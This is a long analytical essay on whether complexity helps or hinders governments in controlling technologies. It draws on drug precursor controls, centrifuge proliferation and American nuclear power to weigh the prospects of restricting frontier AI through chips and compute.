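# Does complexity make a technology easier or harder for governments to control?

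## The argument that complexity helps governments, and the reply that it hinders them

Governments control technologies for many reasons, such as to keep weapons from enemies, drugs off the street or exhaust fumes out of the air. They seldom act only on the finished product. They also license factories, inspect shipments, restrict exports, certify engineers and tell banks whom they may not serve. Each supplier, factory, permit, expert or intermediary is a handle, meaning a point where a government can affect what happens to a technology.

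Some people think governments can control a complicated technology more easily because it has many points at which they can intervene. Others think complexity prevents control, because regulators cannot understand such systems, firms can hide things in them, and large systems are hard to change once built. This disagreement has recurred over drug precursors (the chemicals from which people make illegal drugs), uranium enrichment, nuclear power, banking, car emissions, power grids and the internet. It matters again now because some people want governments to restrict or halt the most advanced artificial intelligence, and others doubt that any government could.

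### Many handles

The argument that complexity helps goes like this:

1. A complicated technology needs many things: materials, machines, factories, specialists, permits, money.
2. Each of these is a place where a government can act, by licensing it, taxing it, inspecting it or cutting it off.
3. Some of them are necessary inputs, without which nobody can make or run the technology.
4. So the more complicated the technology, the more chances a government has to control it.

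The argument depends most on its third premise. Cutting off a supplier does little more than inconvenience a maker who can switch to another source, material or method (substitution). The number of handles alone is therefore a weaker guide to a government's control than it seems. One chokepoint, a necessary input that comes from very few sources and is hard to replace, gives a government more control than a hundred ordinary suppliers. Defenders of the argument can answer that complexity tends to create chokepoints, because few organisations master a very difficult step. This is an empirical claim with a well-known precursor.

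In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell argued that an age generally tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. "A complex weapon makes the strong stronger", he wrote, whereas a simple one "gives claws to the weak". He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as complex weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as simple ones. Before Hiroshima, he noted, it was rumoured that almost anybody could have the atomic bomb once physicists had solved the problem of making it. President Truman's remarks suggested instead that the bomb was enormously expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to make one.

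Orwell was writing about who can possess a weapon, not how a ministry supervises an industry, but the same mechanism applies to both. If production needs a huge concentration of industrial plant, there will be few producers, and whoever controls the plant will control the technology.

The bomb fits Orwell's rule fairly well. Almost eighty years later, nine countries had nuclear weapons while 32 ran nuclear power stations, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2024) in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*. Scharre attributes the difference to international control of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, so the numbers don't show how much is due to the difficulty of making a bomb and how much to treaties and inspectors. Some of the nine, such as North Korea and Pakistan, are also not the industrial giants Orwell had in mind.

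Orwell's own example of the breech-loading rifle does not fit the argument that complex weapons help governments. He called the rifle "a comparatively complex thing" next to the musket it replaced. Yet scores of countries could produce it, it was easy to smuggle, and Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and even Tibetans used it to fight for their independence. Orwell counted rifles among the democratic weapons because they were cheap. That seems right, but it makes cost the deciding property, not complexity. He used "expensive", "difficult to make" and "complex" more or less interchangeably, although a weapon can have many finely fitted parts and still be something that many workshops can make.

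The closest modern statement of the argument also combines complexity with concentration. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says that halting advanced AI would be easier than one might expect because of the "concentration and complexity" of the supply chain for AI chips. The essay is on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book that calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Only one company in the world can carry out some of the steps in making those chips. Strictly speaking, that concentration is what gives a government control. Complexity explains why the concentration lasts, since the essay estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the supply chain.

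### More to understand, more places to hide

The reply starts from the same fact, that complicated technologies involve many things, and reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. A technology with more parts gives a regulator more to understand, and regulators have limited staff and expertise.
2. More parts, firms and sites also mean more places to hide something.
3. More people earn their living from the technology or rely on it, and they will resist changes that cost them.
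4. So the more complicated the technology, the harder it is for a government to control.

The worry about understanding is old. In the middle of the last century Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, warned that machines governed by feedback could behave in ways their makers had not intended. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on this tradition, adds that the more complex of these systems can elude even well-trained operators. An inspector who sees the machine twice a year is in a worse position than they are. The essay also describes a bleaker idea from the political theorist Langdon Winner, that people adopt a technology to improve their lives and then find that they depend on it and have no real say over it. Such dependence strengthens the third premise. It also grows with time,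 which is half of Collingridge's dilemma: early on, nobody knows what to regulate, and later the technology is too entrenched to change.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) named four features of AI research and development that make it hard to regulate. The work can be discreet, with little visible infrastructure; diffuse, with collaborators scattered across the world; discrete, with components that different people design at different times without coordinating; and opaque, so that outsiders cannot see how the product works. Scherer gave the example of scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning software. On one day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries made nineteen changes to its code. Such contributors may have no contract with one another, and a rule in one country reaches only some of them. Scherer added that firms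 could move their AI work abroad.

But Scherer's article also contains a good argument for the other side. The major hazards of the twentieth century, such as nuclear technology and industrial pollution, required expensive facilities. Scherer wrote that this made regulation simpler because usually only large corporations could afford the facilities, their staff had to be on site, and regulators had little trouble identifying and locating those responsible. Scherer expected AI to be different because anyone with a personal computer and an internet connection could contribute to its development from a garage or a dorm room.

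That expectation has held up poorly for the most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of building one now takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. AI's infrastructure needs have therefore moved towards the older pattern, but its development remains opaque. The same report describes how little the public and policymakers know about how developers build, safeguard and test their most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. Even in 2016, Scherer thought effective regulation was possible, partly because large corporations already did so much of the development work.

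### What the two sides mean by "complexity" and "control"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "complexity" to mean different things. It can mean that a technology needs many inputs, that it has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone, or that its inner workings are opaque to outsiders.

Complexity can mean many inputs, interaction between parts, or opacity, and these do not always occur together. A car has about 30,000 parts, as Scherer points out, but it is not very opaque, because its designers, component makers and mechanics all understand how the parts fit together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Scherer also cites, automated share-trading programs reacted to one another and did enormous economic damage very quickly. The cause was the interaction between the programs, not a shortage of suppliers or permits. A single piece of software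 from a single vendor can also be opaque if the vendor keeps the code secret. People who say complexity helps governments are nearly always thinking of inputs, while their opponents are thinking of interaction and opacity.

"Control" is also ambiguous. It can mean blocking a technology, which is stopping or slowing it whatever else results, or steering it, which is getting it to develop or be used in a particular way.

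Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958) traces an ordinary pencil back to cedar from California and Oregon, graphite from Ceylon, clay from Mississippi, wax from Mexico and pumice from Italy for the eraser, and then to the makers of the saws, ropes, ships and paper sacks behind these materials. Read claimed that nobody alive knows how to make a pencil, because each of the millions of people involved contributes only a small part of the knowledge. Read, who had founded an American free-market institute, meant this as an argument against government direction of the economy, and it is a strong argument against detailed direction. An official running the whole business would need to know how to kiln-dry the slats, what goes into the lacquer, and why the leads bake for several hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit.

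Yet Read also remarked that neither the graphite miner nor the logger can be dispensed with. An official who only wanted fewer pencils could therefore close the pencil factories or stop graphite at the ports, without knowing anything about lacquer. Katja Grace (2022) makes the same point about AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, arguing that even ignorant regulation can slow a field. So two people need not disagree when one says that the pencil's complexity makes it easy to control and the other says that it makes control hopeless, because the first is thinking of blocking production, as an embargo does, and the second of directing it, as a five-year plan does.

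The pencil is an imperfect example for both sides. Manufacturers need graphite, but they could replace graphite from Ceylon if another mine would sell to them, so an embargo would have to cover other suppliers too. And some kinds of control are easy, since a government could ban lead in the lacquer, and test for it, without understanding the rest of the pencil.

Simple arithmetic suggests that complexity makes it easier for a government to block a product but harder to dictate how it is made. Suppose a product has thirty necessary inputs, and a government has a one-in-ten chance of cutting off any given one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. Now suppose the government wants to dictate all thirty steps of production, and has a nine-in-ten chance of succeeding at each. The chance of succeeding at all thirty is 0.9³⁰, or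 about 4 per cent. With only five inputs and five steps, the chance of blocking the product falls to 41 per cent and the chance of dictating every step rises to 59 per cent. These assumptions exaggerate both effects, because manufacturers look for substitutes, a smuggler who can evade one embargo can probably evade the next, and most regulations try to change two or three steps rather than thirty.

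### The parts of an AI model

AI contains handles of very different quality, and a few terms are needed to tell them apart.

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. *Training* sets the weights. The developer feeds the model examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its performance. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computation. It runs through billions or trillions of examples and gives the model its general abilities. Later stages adapt the model to particular uses, with less computation and much more human labour.

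*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI models. People usually measure training compute by the total number of arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that figure when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) appeared. According to that paper, the compute used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by spending more and buying more chips, which moved training from dorm rooms to data centres.

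The *specialised chips* in those data centres are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common in mid-2025, cost around $30,000. According to an estimate on the If Anyone Builds It website, chips of this class do AI work tens to thousands of times faster than an ordinary computer's processor. A developer therefore cannot easily substitute consumer hardware.

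A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. Compute matters most for frontier models because developers have generally reached new capabilities by training with more of it.

Expensive training produces a file of numbers called the *model weights*. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A government can count chips and stop them at a border, as it might with the parts of a battleship, but weights are more like Orwell's rifle because they are cheap to reproduce and easy to smuggle.

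A competitor may not even need the file, because it can use *distillation*, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have given models advanced abilities this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, since somebody must first build the teacher, but it spreads existing frontier abilities to people without a large stock of chips.

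## Blocking a technology by controlling something it needs

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country needs to build nuclear weapons: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and a site to build and test the device. Dennis calls the list incomplete. Because the country has to obtain everything it needs, a government can stop it by withholding just one item, provided that the country cannot do without that item or get it elsewhere.

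### The chance of controlling at least one input

Call the number of necessary inputs n, and the chance that a government can control any given one p. The chance that it fails with one input is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails with all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it controls at least one, which is enough to block the technology, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

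With p = 0.1 this gives the figures already met, about 41 per cent for five inputs and 96 per cent for thirty.

Substitution lowers these figures sharply. Suppose makers can find a substitute for 80 per cent of the inputs that a government manages to control. An attempt to block the technology through one input then succeeds only if the government gets control of it (a chance of 0.1) and the maker finds no substitute (0.2), so p = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The chance of blocking a technology with thirty inputs falls from 96 per cent to about 45 per cent. The technology would need about 156 inputs to bring that chance back up to 96 per cent.

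An input with a good substitute isn't strictly necessary, but governments seldom know beforehand which inputs have substitutes. Makers may not know either, since they have no reason to look until their usual supply stops. The 80 per cent also applies only at one point in time. A maker who cannot replace an ingredient this month may manage it in two years, in which case the control has only delayed the technology, so p shrinks with time.

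The independence assumption has at least two problems. One is that the same smugglers can often get a maker past every control. Suppose that half of all makers are so well connected that a government can never control any of their inputs, and that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling each input the other half needs. The average chance is still one in ten, but with thirty inputs the government now blocks only about 50 per cent of makers, and adding more inputs can't raise that above 50 per cent.

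The other problem is that governments have a limited number of inspectors, customs officers and diplomats. A government with a one-in-ten chance of controlling each of five inputs might have only a one-in-sixty chance with each of thirty. Its chance of controlling at least one is then about 40 per cent, slightly lower than with five. More inputs help a government that has enough staff to work on all of them, or that uses the longer list to pick a better target. Picking well matters a great deal in this model, because a government with an even chance of permanently controlling one input is more likely to succeed than one with a 2 per cent chance at each of thirty.

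### Methamphetamine after 1995

Illegal drugs provide evidence of how such controls work in practice, because governments have restricted their ingredients many times, and hospitals, police and drug-testing laboratories keep records. Methamphetamine is the best-studied case. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that the drug is fairly simple to make, but its key precursors come from a complex, large-scale industrial process, and production is concentrated. The complexity of making the precursors therefore gives governments a way to restrict the drug.

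In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers of methamphetamine precursors and closed a company whose chemicals had been reaching illegal laboratories. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) compared prices, purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests before and after, and checked whether the same measures changed for other drugs. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. They found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

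The market recovered fairly quickly. The price rise lasted only four months, according to a systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests took longer to recover, but all were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. The action failed as a permanent block, but it kept a lot of people out of hospital for a while.

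A before-and-after comparison can mistake some other change for the effect of the policy. Here, a general change in policing or hospital practice is an unlikely explanation, because the fall was very large and sudden, and hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not fall with it. It is less clear which government action caused the fall. The Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act, a federal law that tightened control of the same precursors, also took effect in 1995, and other researchers attribute much the same collapse to it. Giommoni and colleagues list the law and the company closure as separate successes, each with a fall in purity of about 70 percentage points, but these are probably two measurements of one event. Both explanations support the idea that losing a critical ingredient can disrupt a market, but a government would spend its money differently depending on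 which one it accepted.

The events of 1995 may not have been typical. Dobkin and colleagues called the interruptions of the mid-1990s, together with a heroin shortage in Australia, probably the largest and most abrupt reductions in drug availability in any developed country in forty years. They therefore studied a more ordinary case, the restrictions that 35 American states introduced between 2004 and 2006 on sales of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. Shops had to limit how much each customer bought, and most states made them ask for identification. Because the states acted at different times, they could compare states that already had a law with those that did not yet have one, which is a stronger design than a single before-and-after comparison.

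The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. The drop was largest among small laboratories, so Dobkin and colleagues estimate that domestic production fell by only about 25 per cent. They found no rise in price after allowing for quality, and no change in consumption, which they measured with workplace and hospital drug tests. People seem to have bought methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at around the same time.

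A later study by Freylejer and Orr, summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, found that controls on precursor chemicals raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. But a switch to Mexican imports cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the effect that the controls would otherwise have had on prices. A government can therefore control a necessary input and still fail if buyers can get the finished product from somewhere the control does not reach.

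Earlier federal laws had led to a simpler kind of substitution. After each one, Dobkin and colleagues write, methamphetamine makers switched to whatever remained unregulated. The 1988 act regulated the precursors as bulk powder but not in processed forms. Later acts covered more products and lowered the permitted quantities, but the 1996 and 2000 acts still exempted some packaging.

### Why some drug controls lasted longer than others

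Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions against drug precursors, mostly in the United States, and classed 14 as effective and 23 as ineffective. Both company closures were effective, as were five of the ten controls on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 controls on retail sales were. Some of the retail laws classed as effective reduced the number of laboratories that police found but did not affect the price or use of the drug, because large producers do not buy their ingredients at pharmacies.

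Some controls failed because they covered chemicals that drug makers were not using. In 2005, for example, the United States regulated mixtures containing a chemical important to heroin production, but producers mostly used the pure chemical, and the rule had no measurable effect on the market. Giommoni and colleagues note that the rule may have kept producers from turning to the mixtures as a fallback, which would not show up in the data. Other controls failed because supply shifted to other countries. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules on methamphetamine precursors, traffickers bought them in neighbouring countries that had not. After Canada introduced controls in 2003, methamphetamine in the United States became purer for a time, apparently because Mexican producers filled the gap.

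The length of the disruption also varied by drug. For methamphetamine, the effects typically lasted four months to two years. An American law that took effect in 1989 disrupted the heroin market for two to five years. A 2006 rule on one chemical used to make cocaine seems to have had effects for at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine makers recover faster because they can easily change ingredients and methods or move their operations, whereas cocaine and heroin producers have fewer substitutes and cannot move production as easily.

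That explanation fits the substitution model well, but the evidence on cocaine and heroin is thin. It comes largely from one team, led by James Cunningham, and the drug-policy scholar Jonathan Caulkins called some of the results "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". Giommoni and colleagues recommend checking the cocaine results against European prices. The whole world gets its cocaine from South America, so if an American rule cut production there, the price should have jumped in Europe as well.

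None of the 26 studies covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most recent American overdose deaths, but newer work does. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science* in 2026, reports that deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. Using American and Canadian government data and discussions among Reddit users, it attributes much of the fall to a disruption in supply, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Maryland Today's *Study*, an article from the university where some of the researchers work, makes the stronger claim that Chinese restrictions on precursors were the most likely cause of the shortage. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* disagrees and mentions rival explanations, including the work of the harm-reduction movement and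 the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died.

Shipping records also give mixed evidence on precursor controls. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), a study from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, found that Mexican controls had coincided with declines in the precursor shipments that analysts could observe, but warned that mislabelling, new routes and corruption could move the trade elsewhere. A few months later, NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) reported that the volume of shipments had stayed broadly stable since 2020, while the routes, intermediary countries, companies and types of chemical had all changed. The stable volume is evidence against a sharp fall in the supply of precursors. Fentanyl could still have become scarce, because makers may need time to learn to use the new chemicals.

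### Uranium enrichment and the skill to build a bomb

Nuclear policy has been a harder test of control through inputs, because states have far more money and patience than drug traffickers. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and weapons need. The gas centrifuge is the machine most associated with the spread of enrichment, and supplier countries have restricted exports of centrifuges and their parts for decades.

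According to the National Security Archive (2012), which publishes declassified American documents, officials and contractors of the US Atomic Energy Commission already had doubts about this policy around 1960. They warned that a determined country could build a centrifuge plant in secret, although it would have to solve some complex technical problems.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that those problems now rarely stop anyone. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, examined the history of about twenty national centrifuge programmes and formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly all states could make a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled imports. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says that thirteen of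 twenty states built enrichment plants without outside help and that several of the rest could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on Kemp's article, says that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, a difference too small to affect the argument.

Kemp's explanation is that the basic centrifuge has stayed the same while the industrial abilities of ordinary countries have grown, so work that once required the world's best workshops became routine. In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, he said the barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. In the model, p for centrifuge parts fell towards zero over a few decades even though the controls stayed in place. Small secret plants are also hard to detect, so a government may not learn until late that its controls have failed. Kemp would put more effort into addressing the reasons states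 want nuclear weapons, such as threats from their neighbours and the status the weapons bring.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, welcomes Kemp's argument but stresses its limits. Kemp does not want to abolish export controls, which force a country to develop its own machines and spend time working out why they fail, and which make high-performance centrifuges harder to get. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), from CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes a broadly similar record for technology with both civilian and military uses. Efforts to deny countries this technology have "slowed but rarely stopped" the determined ones. They have also encouraged those countries to develop it at home, which weakens later controls.

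In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study technology at the University of Edinburgh, put more emphasis on how hard it is to copy a weapon. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and share, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people acquire by practice and by working alongside someone who already has it. They argue that designing nuclear weapons takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, and that even the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, underestimated how much they would need. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff.

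*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, draws its historical evidence from attempts to copy nuclear technology. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet designers took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original, despite having excellent physicists and Stalin's full support. Britain also tried to copy the American design. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, the job took longer than the Manhattan Project and led to a noticeably different weapon. Iraq later bought a lot of equipment abroad and then needed time to learn how to use it.

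The Soviet Union also had to produce its plutonium amid the ruins of the war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so nobody can tell from the four years alone how much of the delay was due to missing skill. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and say that South Africa did so to some extent. The need for tacit knowledge seems to slow the spread of sophisticated weapons more reliably than it prevents a first, crude one.

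Kemp and MacKenzie and Spinardi are partly discussing different items on Dennis's list. Kemp writes about how a country gets its fissile material, while MacKenzie and Spinardi write mostly about what it does next. Both positions could be right. If weapons design were hard enough, cheap centrifuges would not matter, because lacking one input is enough to stop a country from building a weapon. The two positions also overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. Kemp thinks the remaining hard part is running a research and development programme, and names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose own institutions held them back. An organisation's ability to run such a programme is largely tacit too. They disagree about whether the difficulty is great enough to build a policy on, and Kemp has the better evidence for basic centrifuges, because so many countries have built them.

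Tacit skill is hard for a maker to acquire, but it gives other governments little to control, because they cannot confiscate a country's experience the way they can stop a crate at a port. A government can try to keep its experienced people from taking jobs abroad, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* mentions the worry that aspiring nuclear states might recruit unemployed weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nuclear states disarmed and stopped training designers, the skill would be lost when the people who had it died, and anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to go through something like inventing them again. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has since built a theory of disarmament partly on this idea, which applies to countries that choose to give up the bomb. Against a country that wants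 one, tacit knowledge is useful mainly because it lengthens the delay that other controls produce.

Control of weapons-grade material, which Scharre credited for the small number of nuclear-armed states, probably helped, but that number also depended heavily on countries that could have built a bomb not wanting one. Kemp points out that most countries capable of making the material, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of building weapons, and he thinks alliances, trade and international disapproval explain this better than any technical barrier. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined and which he thinks its members see as good for their own security.

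AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on whether governments could halt AI, claims that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent the spread of existing technology. Once a technology exists, others have a design to follow and know that the effort is worthwhile. The essay notes that India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear capabilities similar to those the United States and the Soviet Union had in the 1940s and 1950s. Together with Kemp's concession about high-performance centrifuges, this suggests that controls have been better at keeping latecomers from the best versions of a technology than from the oldest, though even the oldest nuclear weapons are dangerous.

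### Which handles hold

A control has no effect if makers do not need the thing it restricts, as with the chemical mixtures of 2005. The input must also be necessary to any producers who could replace the ones the control stops. Small American laboratories needed pharmacy medicines, but the large producers who could take over their customers did not. A government choosing a target should therefore ask who would supply the market if the control worked perfectly.

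An input with few sources is easier to control because a government has fewer firms to watch and fewer foreign governments to persuade. The American states in the retail study had to regulate thousands of shops, and doing so changed the price of methamphetamine less than closing one company had. But having few sources within a country is not enough if people can get the input from neighbouring countries, as the Czech authorities found. The United States has sought its allies' cooperation in its export controls on AI chips for the same reason.

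How long a control on an input lasts depends mostly on how quickly makers can find a substitute. Methamphetamine makers found one within months of the 1995 action. Centrifuge programmes took years, but over several decades, as industry around the world became more skilled, it supplied many of the substitutes they needed. None of these controls lasted for ever, so a government should use the time it gains, for example to treat addicts, negotiate with a hostile neighbour or prepare a replacement control before the old one stops working. Controls on a technology that is still improving may last longer, because latecomers have to catch up while the technology keeps advancing.

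Finally, the government must be able to see the input and what makers do when they lose it. Wholesale chemical companies keep records and have addresses, but a small centrifuge plant can escape notice. Visibility also depends on the programme as a whole. Mackenzie and Spinardi report that American intelligence followed South Africa's small, secret bomb programme in reasonable detail, though this did not stop it.

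Complexity helps a government block a technology when it makes the technology depend on an input with these features. Methamphetamine's precursors, for example, are hard enough to manufacture that few companies make them. But even real technical difficulty declines over time, as it did with the basic centrifuge, so a government that relies on it needs to keep checking how many other people have learned to do the work.

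## Why stopping a technology asks less of a government than steering it

A government can sometimes stop a technology by cutting off one input, but steering it requires many steps to go right. Officials have to write a rule that works, and designers, suppliers, builders, inspectors and operators all have to follow it. The government then needs every step to succeed, much as the technology's makers do.

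Suppose each step has a 98 per cent chance of going as the government intends, instead of the 90 per cent that gave it a 4 per cent chance of dictating thirty steps of production. If the policy has five independent steps, the chance that all of them go right is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. With thirty steps, it is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. To get back to 90 per cent, the government would need each of the thirty steps to go right about 99.65 per cent of the time.

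The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky multiplied probabilities in this way in their book *Implementation*, and found it paradoxical that any American federal programme succeeded. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that the result depends on the model's assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special kind of policy. The 0.98 above is also invented, so the 55 per cent is only an illustration.

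The calculation also assumes that one failed step means the whole policy fails. In the example, an average of 29.4 of the thirty steps succeed, which would be a very good result for a government trying to reduce total exhaust fumes but might not be for one trying to prevent a reactor accident. The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. If officials notice every failure and can try once more with the same odds, the chance that all thirty steps succeed rises to about 99 per cent. Steering is therefore much more likely to work than the 55 per cent figure suggests, unless a single failure does great harm or is slow and expensive to correct.

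### Slowing a field without understanding it

Grace argues that even ignorant regulation can slow a field, because a thing can fail in many more ways than it can work. Breaking a car takes much less knowledge than making it run well. She thinks public hostility can have the same effect, since people have held back genetic engineering without knowing how it works.

Grace qualifies the argument by saying that speeding up one particular thing is "a very different story" and might require understanding it. The same is probably true of slowing only the dangerous part of a field while leaving the useful part alone. Four years later, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she repeated that badly aimed AI regulation would very often just cause unintended slowing.

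Her evidence is a list of valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns appear to have slowed. For example, from the 1970s to the 2000s the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list shows that regulators can slow a field, but not how often a badly designed rule does so. Some poorly informed rules have no effect, such as the 2005 controls on chemical mixtures that heroin producers did not need. The difference seems to be whether makers can get around the rule, and a company cannot get a vaccine approved without testing it on people. An official who knows very little about a technology can still obstruct it, but only by controlling a step that its makers cannot avoid.

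### How American nuclear power stalled

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, projected that reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s.

Several officials could each delay a company that wanted to build a reactor. The company needed a federal construction permit and then, after spending most of the money, a separate operating licence. Opponents could contest both at hearings and then in court. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh each plant's environmental effects itself, which forced it to rewrite its licensing rules. States and counties also had powers. In 1976 California barred new plants until the federal government approved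 a way to dispose of their waste. Suffolk County in New York refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant, which its owner finished but never ran commercially.

Delay alone can ruin a project like this, because construction accounts for most of the cost of nuclear electricity and the owner pays interest until the plant opens. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, describe how one mistake spreads. A supplier finds an error in a drawing of a component and sends the drawing back to the reactor's designer. The factory loses time, construction workers wait for the part, and the owner pays for the engineers, the factory, the idle workers and the extra interest. One failure makes others more likely, whereas the simple multiplication assumes that the steps are independent.

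*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. It cites a survey in which plants begun after 1970 exceeded their estimated costs by an average of 241 per cent, before interest. Costs rose even for the four standard designs that companies built in large numbers, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Companies cancelled all the reactors they had ordered after 1974, and after 1978 they ordered no more for about thirty years.

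Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on muddling along, attributes the halt in new American nuclear plants to ordinary regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which became the regulator in 1975, kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomic. Enforcing them did not require a police state, and the rest of the economy continued to grow. Heninger describes a gap of 45 years, from 1978 to 2023, but admits that this is not quite fair, because it runs from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. Measured from one start to the next, the gap was still about 35 years.

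If Heninger is right, the case supports Grace's argument unusually well, because the regulator was trying to steer nuclear power toward safety. It had no policy of ending construction, but it produced a result close to a ban.

The cost studies support only part of this reading. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than to the materials, labour and equipment used directly in the plant. A government cost database listed several explanations in 1988, many of which involve regulation: safety rules multiplied, designs changed during construction to meet them, and managers were preoccupied with inspections. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of the reactor containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained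 only part of the increase. Workers on recent projects have been up to thirteen times less productive than the industry expected.

The same database shows how much management mattered. Among similar American plants entering service in 1987, a well-run one cost $1.456 billion before interest and took 72 months to build, while the median plant cost $2.529 billion and took 98 months. The same federal regulator oversaw all these plants, so strict rules alone cannot explain why the median plant cost 74 per cent more. Regulation could still explain some of the gap, because a new rule disrupts a half-built plant more than one still being planned.

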